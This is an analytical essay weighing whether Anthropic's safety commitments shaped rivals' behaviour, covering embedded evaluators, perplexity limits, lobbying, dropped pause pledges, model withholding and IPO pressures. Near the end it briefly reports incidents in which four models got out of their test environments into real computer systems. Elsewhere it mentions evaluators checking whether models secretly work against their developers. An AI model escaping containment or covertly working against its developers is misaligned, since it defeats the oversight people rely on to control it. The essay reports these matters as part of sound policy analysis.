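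The case that Anthropic influenced its rivals is stronger for its training method. In December 2024, OpenAI described deliberative alignment, a technique that teaches a reasoning model the text of its safety rules and trains it to think about them before answering. This is closer to Anthropic's constitutional AI than to the older method, in which only the human raters saw the rules, and OpenAI's researchers discussed constitutional AI as earlier work. Scientists normally treat useful published results this way, and Amodei says this is one way the race to the top works.

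Rivals may also have influenced Anthropic. Claude's first constitution was a fairly short list of principles. Its 2026 replacement is a long document that explains its reasoning and ranks its priorities, as OpenAI's Model Spec already did.

### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are the clearest sign of Anthropic's influence, because OpenAI publicly responded to the proposal the same day. On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

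Both companies had used outside testers before. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of unreleased models since GPT-4. METR explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was an informal pilot under a non-disclosure agreement, that it had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and that nobody should call the work an audit. Disclosure was still restricted in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published.

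OpenAI had brought outside evaluators into the company before Amodei publicly proposed the idea. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI's staff accompanied them, and the computers they used never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. Because METR had already helped to test the idea, it deserves much of the credit here, as it does for the frameworks. Amodei turned a cautious experiment into a public commitment that a competitor felt obliged to match.

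Neither company found the commitment easy to keep. In October, Reuters found that both had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). A person familiar with Anthropic's negotiations said the company had recently become more open. On 15 October, Anthropic announced its terms with METR (CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Six METR employees had office space, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic gave its other evaluators less access. SecureBio, which was reviewing the biological and chemical part of a risk report, still needed the company's approval to publish.

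OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out what each will do:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed something broader.
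- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, with a longer study planned for early 2027.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The table compares Amodei's proposal with what the two companies have done.

| | Amodei's proposal | METR at Anthropic | The four at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | About eleven weeks for the first review | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
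| Access | Like an employee's | Similar to internal risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Set separately for each project, with no access to Slack |
| Checks on whether the company keeps its commitments | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publication | Reports incidents | Anthropic has no veto, and METR can publicly question redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

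Researchers who spoke to NPR thought OpenAI's arrangement fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

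These rules matter because a worried employee often knows where to look. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, until OpenAI fired him and two other safety researchers. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak has a grievance, but the written terms support his claim. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

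OpenAI has therefore carried out only part of the pledge. The evaluators it chose are credible, and Apollo's terms prevent OpenAI from removing a finding just because it is unfavourable. But no outsider has employee-like access, and nobody is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also connected the scheme to the White House Accord rather than to Altman's promise. In the same week, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and about eighty other incidents. After that summer, OpenAI would have wanted respectable outsiders inside the company whatever Anthropic did. Anthropic's example probably explains why Altman promised so much on 12 September, but it explains less of what OpenAI delivered in November.

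### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026 OpenAI took the first step, and Anthropic had to decide whether to follow. Altman and Brockman had called for common limits on how capable AI becomes, to be relaxed as safety methods improve. Their call came a few hours after Amodei's second essay, was less detailed and gave government no role, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed a way to measure such limits and disclosed the company's own figures.

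To calculate perplexity, researchers give a model text it has not seen before. The model reads it one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability, *p*, for the token that actually comes next. Over *N* tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (the sum of log *p* over all the tokens)

A perfect predictor would score 0. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began producing major mathematical results about 0.76. If these scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the right token an average probability of about 37% and the recent model about 47%. These averages are geometric means, which confident mistakes lower sharply. Pachocki expects unpredictable new abilities at scores around 0.68 to 0.70, or an average probability of about 50%. He wants companies to agree on a score that none will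 go below until they reach a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

Pachocki openly acknowledges perplexity's weaknesses. It misses gains made after pretraining, including those from step-by-step reasoning, and companies use different test texts. OpenAI's figures come from its own private code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more capable. He still thinks the measure is useful. Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date for one, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

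Microsoft followed within days, testing its MAI-2 Base model on the same text with OpenAI's permission and reporting 0.819, close to the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Anthropic did not publish a figure. According to Mowshowitz's summary, it responded that it prefers to evaluate capabilities directly, but it did not name an alternative measure. He acknowledges that Anthropic may have a good legal excuse, since American securities law restricts what it can say until 14 December, after its stock market listing. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, suspects that the redacted parts of METR's report already contain the equivalent numbers.

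A few weeks of silence during a legal quiet period doesn't prove bad faith, and Anthropic may be right that perplexity is a poor basis for a limit. But this disclosure was more open about pretraining than anything Anthropic had published, and it came from the company whose untrustworthiness is supposed to justify Anthropic's existence. A defender of Anthropic could argue that Amodei's call for pacing prompted the disclosure, and the timing of Altman and Brockman's post fits that. If so, Anthropic's influence now depends partly on whether it responds when a rival goes further.

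### Anthropic's lobbying

A company can also change its rivals' behaviour by supporting laws that bind them. Anthropic has generally supported stronger AI laws than other large developers have, though usually after asking for changes.

SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and would have let the state sue them. Anthropic refused to support the original version, partly because it let the state penalise developers before any harm had occurred. After legislators accepted several of Anthropic's amendments, Dario Amodei wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic's position was better than OpenAI's by the standards of the AI risk community, but it hardly led the industry, since Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, endorsed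 the bill more plainly.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's next attempt, about three weeks before Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version and took a political risk by supporting regulation at the time. The law may do more to spread safer practices than any example Anthropic set, because even a company that never admired the RSP now has to publish a framework. Calvin complains that Anthropic was then the first to write a second, weaker framework to comply with such rules, and that it contains nothing binding about models used only inside the company. Amodei defends this as necessary flexibility.

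New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. In June 2025 Jack Clark criticised the bill as too broad and worried about its effect on smaller companies. That December, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version closer to California's law, which Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed. It takes effect in January 2027.

Anthropic's reputation for supporting regulation suffered most from a draft federal bill that Politico published on 16 October 2026. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes the bill. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have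 to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and no other federal agency could act on its own. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which make up much of SB 53.

Many of the critics normally side with Anthropic. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill is weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan compromise already before Congress, and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says the bill contradicts Anthropic's June statement that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". The two conflict only if the proposed law is not strong, which is what the critics argue.

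Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the best partial defence of Anthropic's draft bill, by Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI. Bullock called the bill "pretty reasonable" and noted that other frontier companies had proposed nothing similar. The bill has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on auditors' access to information. It is weaker mainly on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, powers that a president could abuse to punish a company he disliked. Anthropic had reason to worry about such abuse after its dispute with the Pentagon. But the weaker provisions would also protect Anthropic from a government with good reasons to intervene, and political support for regulation had grown since legislators introduced the FRONTIER Act.

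In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, as saying that the company had shared the draft bill with only a few congressional offices and would revise the part about state laws. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled it better. In November, he outlined much more ambitious legislation, including embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

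The draft shows how Anthropic's influence could work against safety. Legislators who want a weak law can say that even a safety-focused company asked for nothing stronger, and other developers are unlikely to volunteer for more. This harm is still hypothetical because the draft, unlike SB 53, has not become law.

### Independent ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index, which is a rough test of whether rivals have caught up. Outside experts use public evidence and companies' survey answers to grade each company in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. In survey answers published in July 2025, for example, OpenAI listed government institutes and private groups that had tested its o3 model, and said it had given them early versions as well as the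 final candidates (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The institute averages the experts' scores on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) |

Over these five months, OpenAI's gap with Anthropic shrank by about a third, from 0.54 to 0.36, and Google DeepMind's shrank by a similar proportion, from 0.88 to 0.59. Meta and xAI stayed far behind, although they compete for many of the same customers and recruits. If Anthropic's example is improving safety practices across the industry, it has so far had the most effect on companies that already employed many people worried about AI.

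The changes are small, and the institute revised its panel and indicators between the two editions. A company can also raise its grade by disclosing more without becoming safer. Both editions came out before the incidents and pledges of 2026, so they don't measure whether OpenAI's practices have since improved or worsened.

No company scored above a D in either edition for existential safety, the area that covers plans for keeping control of AI smarter than people. Anthropic's lead over its rivals comes from the other five areas. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which suggests the low grade was fair.

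## Costs Anthropic accepted and commitments it loosened

The argument that Anthropic's founding was justified because the company is careful holds only if Anthropic gives something up when safety and business conflict. If it never did, it would be one more competitor with unusually good research. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. An early example is its decision to hold Claude back in 2022, but it then had about fifty people and nothing on sale. By 2026 it had billions in revenue, a close rival in OpenAI and a stock market listing to prepare for, so that year is a better test.

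### The promise to pause

In case its models became dangerous faster than it learned to make them safe, Anthropic pledged in its first RSP, in 2023, to halt or withhold models if it could not guarantee proper safety measures in advance, as Murgia describes it. Anthropic meant the pledge to hold even if competitors carried on, but by 2025 the policy had an escape clause for cases in which a rival was less careful.

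Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0, issued in February 2026. According to Goldman, Anthropic will no longer unilaterally hold back from developing a model "simply because it did not yet know how to make that model safe". Zarkesh, citing an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, says Anthropic removed its commitment to pause capabilities progress unilaterally under certain conditions. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

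In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop if it could not make its next model safe enough by its own standards, even if a competitor close behind carried on. Now it may continue in that situation. This is also where keeping the promise would have hurt Anthropic most, since a company with a long lead can pause without losing it.

Anthropic's reasons were pressure from competitors and a lack of faith in unilateral pledges. *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026) adds that Anthropic now thinks some future protections may be difficult or impossible without collective action across the industry. These reasons are serious, because if Anthropic stops and a careless company overtakes it, the world may be in more danger than before. But this was just as true in 2023, and competition was the main reason to make a promise in advance, since nobody needs a promise to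 do what they would do anyway. A defender can say that Anthropic had hoped other companies would make the same promise, but they copied its framework and kept their escape clauses.

Anthropic could still pause after dropping the promise, but outsiders can't count on it beforehand. Neither can rivals who might hold back if they were sure Anthropic would. They have to trust Anthropic's leaders to judge correctly at the time, when those leaders will have the most to lose.

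Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned the same month. In a farewell post quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, he wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". The remark is too general to be evidence about the RSP, but he was well placed to notice such pressures.

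### The Pentagon's terms

Also in February, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or for weapons that kill without a human decision. The Trump administration had asked the company to remove guardrails from its models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. After the refusal, the administration publicly cut ties with Anthropic, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, said he was declaring it a "supply chain risk". This label can keep a company's products out of work that contractors do for the Pentagon.

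The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices, because the government imposed the punishment and Anthropic could not have staged it. The extent of the harm is less clear. Goldman reported in early March that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen 36% in two weeks, so its other customers were evidently not frightened off. But Amodei could not have known this when he refused, and a hostile government can do a company a lot of harm later. In October Anthropic still listed the Pentagon among the risks to its business (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

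OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, and Google followed. OpenAI claimed to have negotiated its own safeguards. Amodei did not believe this, and in a leaked memo to staff he called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and "safety theater". OpenAI did no harm by signing unless its safeguards were weaker than those Anthropic had asked for, in which case it profited from Anthropic's restraint. Outsiders can't tell which is true without reading the contracts. Either way, the Pentagon had other suppliers almost immediately, so the refusal did little to limit what it could do with AI.

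The refusal also covered only two uses of Claude. Anthropic was already doing military work, and Goldman relays a *Washington Post* report that American forces were using Claude, inside a targeting system built by Palantir, to help choose targets in Iran during the dispute. Neither of Anthropic's objections was about slowing down AI, and a company might resist a government over surveillance while still being unwilling to fall behind OpenAI.

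### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos Preview was a closer test of whether it was willing to fall behind. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model, which was unusually good at cybersecurity, was too dangerous for the public. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, which The State of AI describes as limited-access. Amodei later wrote on X that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The post appears in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay by a software developer who is very critical of the company.

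The public could see that Mythos was not on general sale, but the size of the lost lead is Amodei's own estimate, though a plausible one. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, so four months is a large part of a model's commercial life. Still, Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter, when most customers could not buy Mythos, so its other models were selling very well.

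Anthropic may also have been short of chips. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that from May it signed agreements for up to $120.5 billion of computing power from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. If it was short, it might have struggled to serve a new flagship model to everyone in April, and so have given up less by being cautious than Amodei suggests. This is only a guess, and a shortage of chips would not explain why Anthropic publicly called its product dangerous.

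The restriction did not work perfectly, as Tech Trenches notes that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Rivals did not slow down either, but they had not caught up by June, when Claude Fable 5 set its record on Epoch's index. Anthropic therefore gave up only part of its lead. As with the first Claude in 2022, competitors could not buy the model but could learn from the announcement what was possible.

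### Zero data retention

Many banks and hospitals want zero data retention, which means that an AI company keeps no copy of what they send to a model or what it sends back. Anthropic had decided not to offer this with Fable 5 because it wanted to check the records for signs of misuse, but in September it gave in to customers and reversed the decision. Zarkesh cites the reversal as an example of a safety policy giving way under competitive pressure.

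Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) described a new system that the company had worked on with more than a hundred customers. The records would stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, while Anthropic's safeguards would still look for misuse. The system would arrive in phases from the autumn. Until it was ready, eligible customers could have zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

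Anthropic reversed its refusal to offer zero retention but did not abandon monitoring. If the new system works, customers will get privacy and Anthropic will keep most of its ability to catch misuse. In the meantime, though, Anthropic was giving up some of that ability. It said in its announcement that it had seen cases of stolen business customer credentials, and that these are hard to detect without watching the traffic.

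The commercial reason is clear. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic discusses Fable's data retention problem in its prospectus, and that the company's growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter. He also blames the slowdown on unpopular models and strong competition from GPT-6 Astra, so data retention was at most one cause.

This small concession fits poorly with the theory that customers will reward a careful company. A bank will pay for a model that does not embarrass it, but it has much less reason to accept an inconvenience that mainly protects other people from misuse of a stolen account. A company that insists on one may lose the bank's business.

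### The delays of November 2026

Amodei's essay of 30 November announced several steps at once:

- Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy it. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then.
- After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that Amodei calls this experimental. Safety research is exempt.
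- It put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at flagging misuse.
- It moved technical staff to security, safety and alignment, and began setting up computers that protect weights better, according to Scripps News.

In September, Anthropic agreed to let some customers use its best models without Anthropic keeping the records that help it detect misuse. Soon afterward, it was holding back releases until it could detect misuse better, which seems inconsistent with the September decision.

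Most of these steps are hard to check from outside:

| Step | What outsiders can check | What depends on Anthropic's word |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed pretraining | Anthropic disclosed it to investors, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk | The original date, and when pretraining really starts |
| 14-day wait | Nothing directly | Whether staff comply, and what counts as safety research |
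| Hold on releases | Whether new frontier models go on general sale | Which models it is holding, and when its detection is good enough |
| Staff moved to safety | Nothing directly | How many people moved, and what they now do |

Embedded evaluators could check much of the right-hand column. Tech Trenches complains that Amodei's essay does not say anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log. It also quotes Amodei's statement that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", which he made to argue for a law.

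NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic first disclosed the pretraining delay in its prospectus on 26 October. The company said there that it was strengthening its protections against the theft of model weights and intellectual property. These protections have commercial as well as safety value, because a thief could use stolen weights to compete with Anthropic as well as misuse them. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. However, according to the same report, Anthropic did suspend some cybersecurity tests and pause its riskier reinforcement learning in response to incidents in which four models got out of their test environments and into real computer systems.

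The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants Congress to require. If Anthropic trained a frontier model every three months, a 14-day wait would keep the newest one out of capabilities research about 15% of the time, and researchers could still use its predecessor. A 90-day wait would keep them a whole generation behind. The shorter wait may help in working out how to run such a rule, but it will hardly slow a company whose research METR thinks has about doubled in speed.

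Pausing pretraining for six weeks is a larger concession. In a LessWrong discussion of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one participant supposed that the transition to very powerful AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic gets there first and a 60% chance if someone else does. Dropping out would then be a bad bet, because it would leave the world with the 60% chance.

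The same numbers can also justify a delay. If Anthropic has an even chance of being first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%. Suppose six weeks of extra work would raise the chance of a good outcome if Anthropic is first from 80% to 82%. The overall chance would then rise to 71%, minus about 0.2 points for each percentage point the delay takes off Anthropic's chance of being first. Anthropic could therefore lose up to about 4.5 points of that chance and the delay would still make a good outcome more likely.

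If its rivals would succeed only 40% of the time, Anthropic can accept losing only about 2.4 points. These figures are invented, but they make Zarkesh's worry more precise. The worse Anthropic thinks of OpenAI and Google, the less delay it can justify to itself.

### What rivals did in the autumn

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. None of this suggests that Google was slowing down, but it doesn't show that Google exploited Anthropic's delay either, because Google must have started work on those models long before Anthropic disclosed anything.

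OpenAI did hold back that autumn. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns. It had earlier paused some training after the attack on Hugging Face. Both decisions came before Anthropic's delay became public, and OpenAI had its own incidents to respond to. It released GPT-6.2 on 17 November. On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders said they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. Tech Trenches points out that they gave no numerical limit, timetable or means of enforcement.

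Rivals therefore took advantage of Anthropic's refusal in February, carried on as usual while it held back Mythos, and have had hardly any time to react to the steps of 30 November. The LessWrong participant suspects that OpenAI's own slowdown, and Chinese companies falling behind, made it easier for Anthropic to delay. If so, Anthropic waited when it had fairly little to lose by waiting. That is sensible, but outsiders can learn less from it about what Anthropic would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

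### Pressure from the stock market listing

A company that sells shares must tell investors what might hurt its business, so its prospectus is a useful place to look for commercial pressure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that the filing uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times and warns that "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". Lawyers insert such warnings to prevent lawsuits, and a company would be foolish to guarantee investors a benefit to humanity, though critics have made fun of the contrast.

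Anthropic's prospectus for investors is more revealing. Mowshowitz reads it as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business, with Anthropic warning that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. He also concludes that Anthropic will not limit the pace of frontier development on its own, apart from letting in evaluators. A month later Amodei announced steps that Anthropic was taking alone, so the company has done somewhat more than Mowshowitz expected. But Anthropic aims to use Claude to build better versions of Claude, the same process that Amodei wants Congress to put a speed limit on.

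Anthropic told investors that new models might arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS that Anthropic was "asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company also said it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and can't guarantee that it will get them right. More depends on those calls now that Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause.

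Anthropic is under more pressure from its suppliers than from its shareholders, whom the founders can outvote. Since late 2025 it has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at the rate of early 2026, and it owes the money regardless of how its business does. It expects to pay SpaceXAI alone about $3.1 billion a month from December. Prices are also falling. OpenAI made a fivefold cut in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. To cover fixed bills at lower prices, Anthropic needs to keep selling more, and most of its sales come from its newest models.

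Anthropic can still afford a short delay. At the end of June it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, and the listing has brought in at least $81 billion more. Six weeks of sales at the third-quarter rate come to nearly $8 billion, and a six-week delay would lose only the sales that depend on having the next model sooner. A pause of a year or two would be much harder to afford, because the bills would continue while customers moved to better models elsewhere. The contracts therefore put little pressure on decisions like the one in November, but a great deal on the kind of pause that Anthropic promised in 2023.

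### Whether the steps were marketing

Tech Trenches argues that the November announcements were largely a performance. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and the company had told investors about the delay as a risk before presenting it to the public as leadership. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 ten days before the listing. Tech Trenches says Anthropic's warnings in 2026 repeatedly came close to a product launch or a fundraising event, but admits that it can't prove anybody planned this. When companies launch products every few weeks, almost any announcement will come close to a launch.

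Another LessWrong participant asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and was moving its chips to the next stage of training, as it would have done anyway. The published facts do not rule this out. Others answered that faking a pause would be a serious risk, because an employee would probably expose it and Anthropic would lose a lot of trust for very little gain.

Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, objects to the law Amodei wants. He says it would let companies that can afford "armies of lawyers" write the rules and shut out newcomers, and that Amodei has not explained who would control the regulators. But the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small company would face those legal costs only once it had become a serious competitor.

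The order of events is some evidence against the marketing theory. Anthropic disclosed the delay in a list of risks to investors while it was trying to sell shares, and admitted that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". A company that wanted only good publicity could have published the essay first. Even Zarkesh, who had left before Anthropic announced the steps, counts them as real sacrifices.

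Investors did not treat the announcement as bad news. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Tech Trenches points out that MSCI added the stock to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy it, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay.

If caution does help sales, Amodei's defenders and his critics are describing the same thing, since the race to the top depends on careful practices being profitable. But profitable practices can't show that Anthropic would choose safety at a loss. The February refusal and the restriction on Mythos are better evidence of that than the November steps, because Anthropic had more to lose and less reason to expect a reward.

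January may be a better test. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment, but by then its models will be getting old by its customers' standards, and Google and OpenAI may have released stronger ones.
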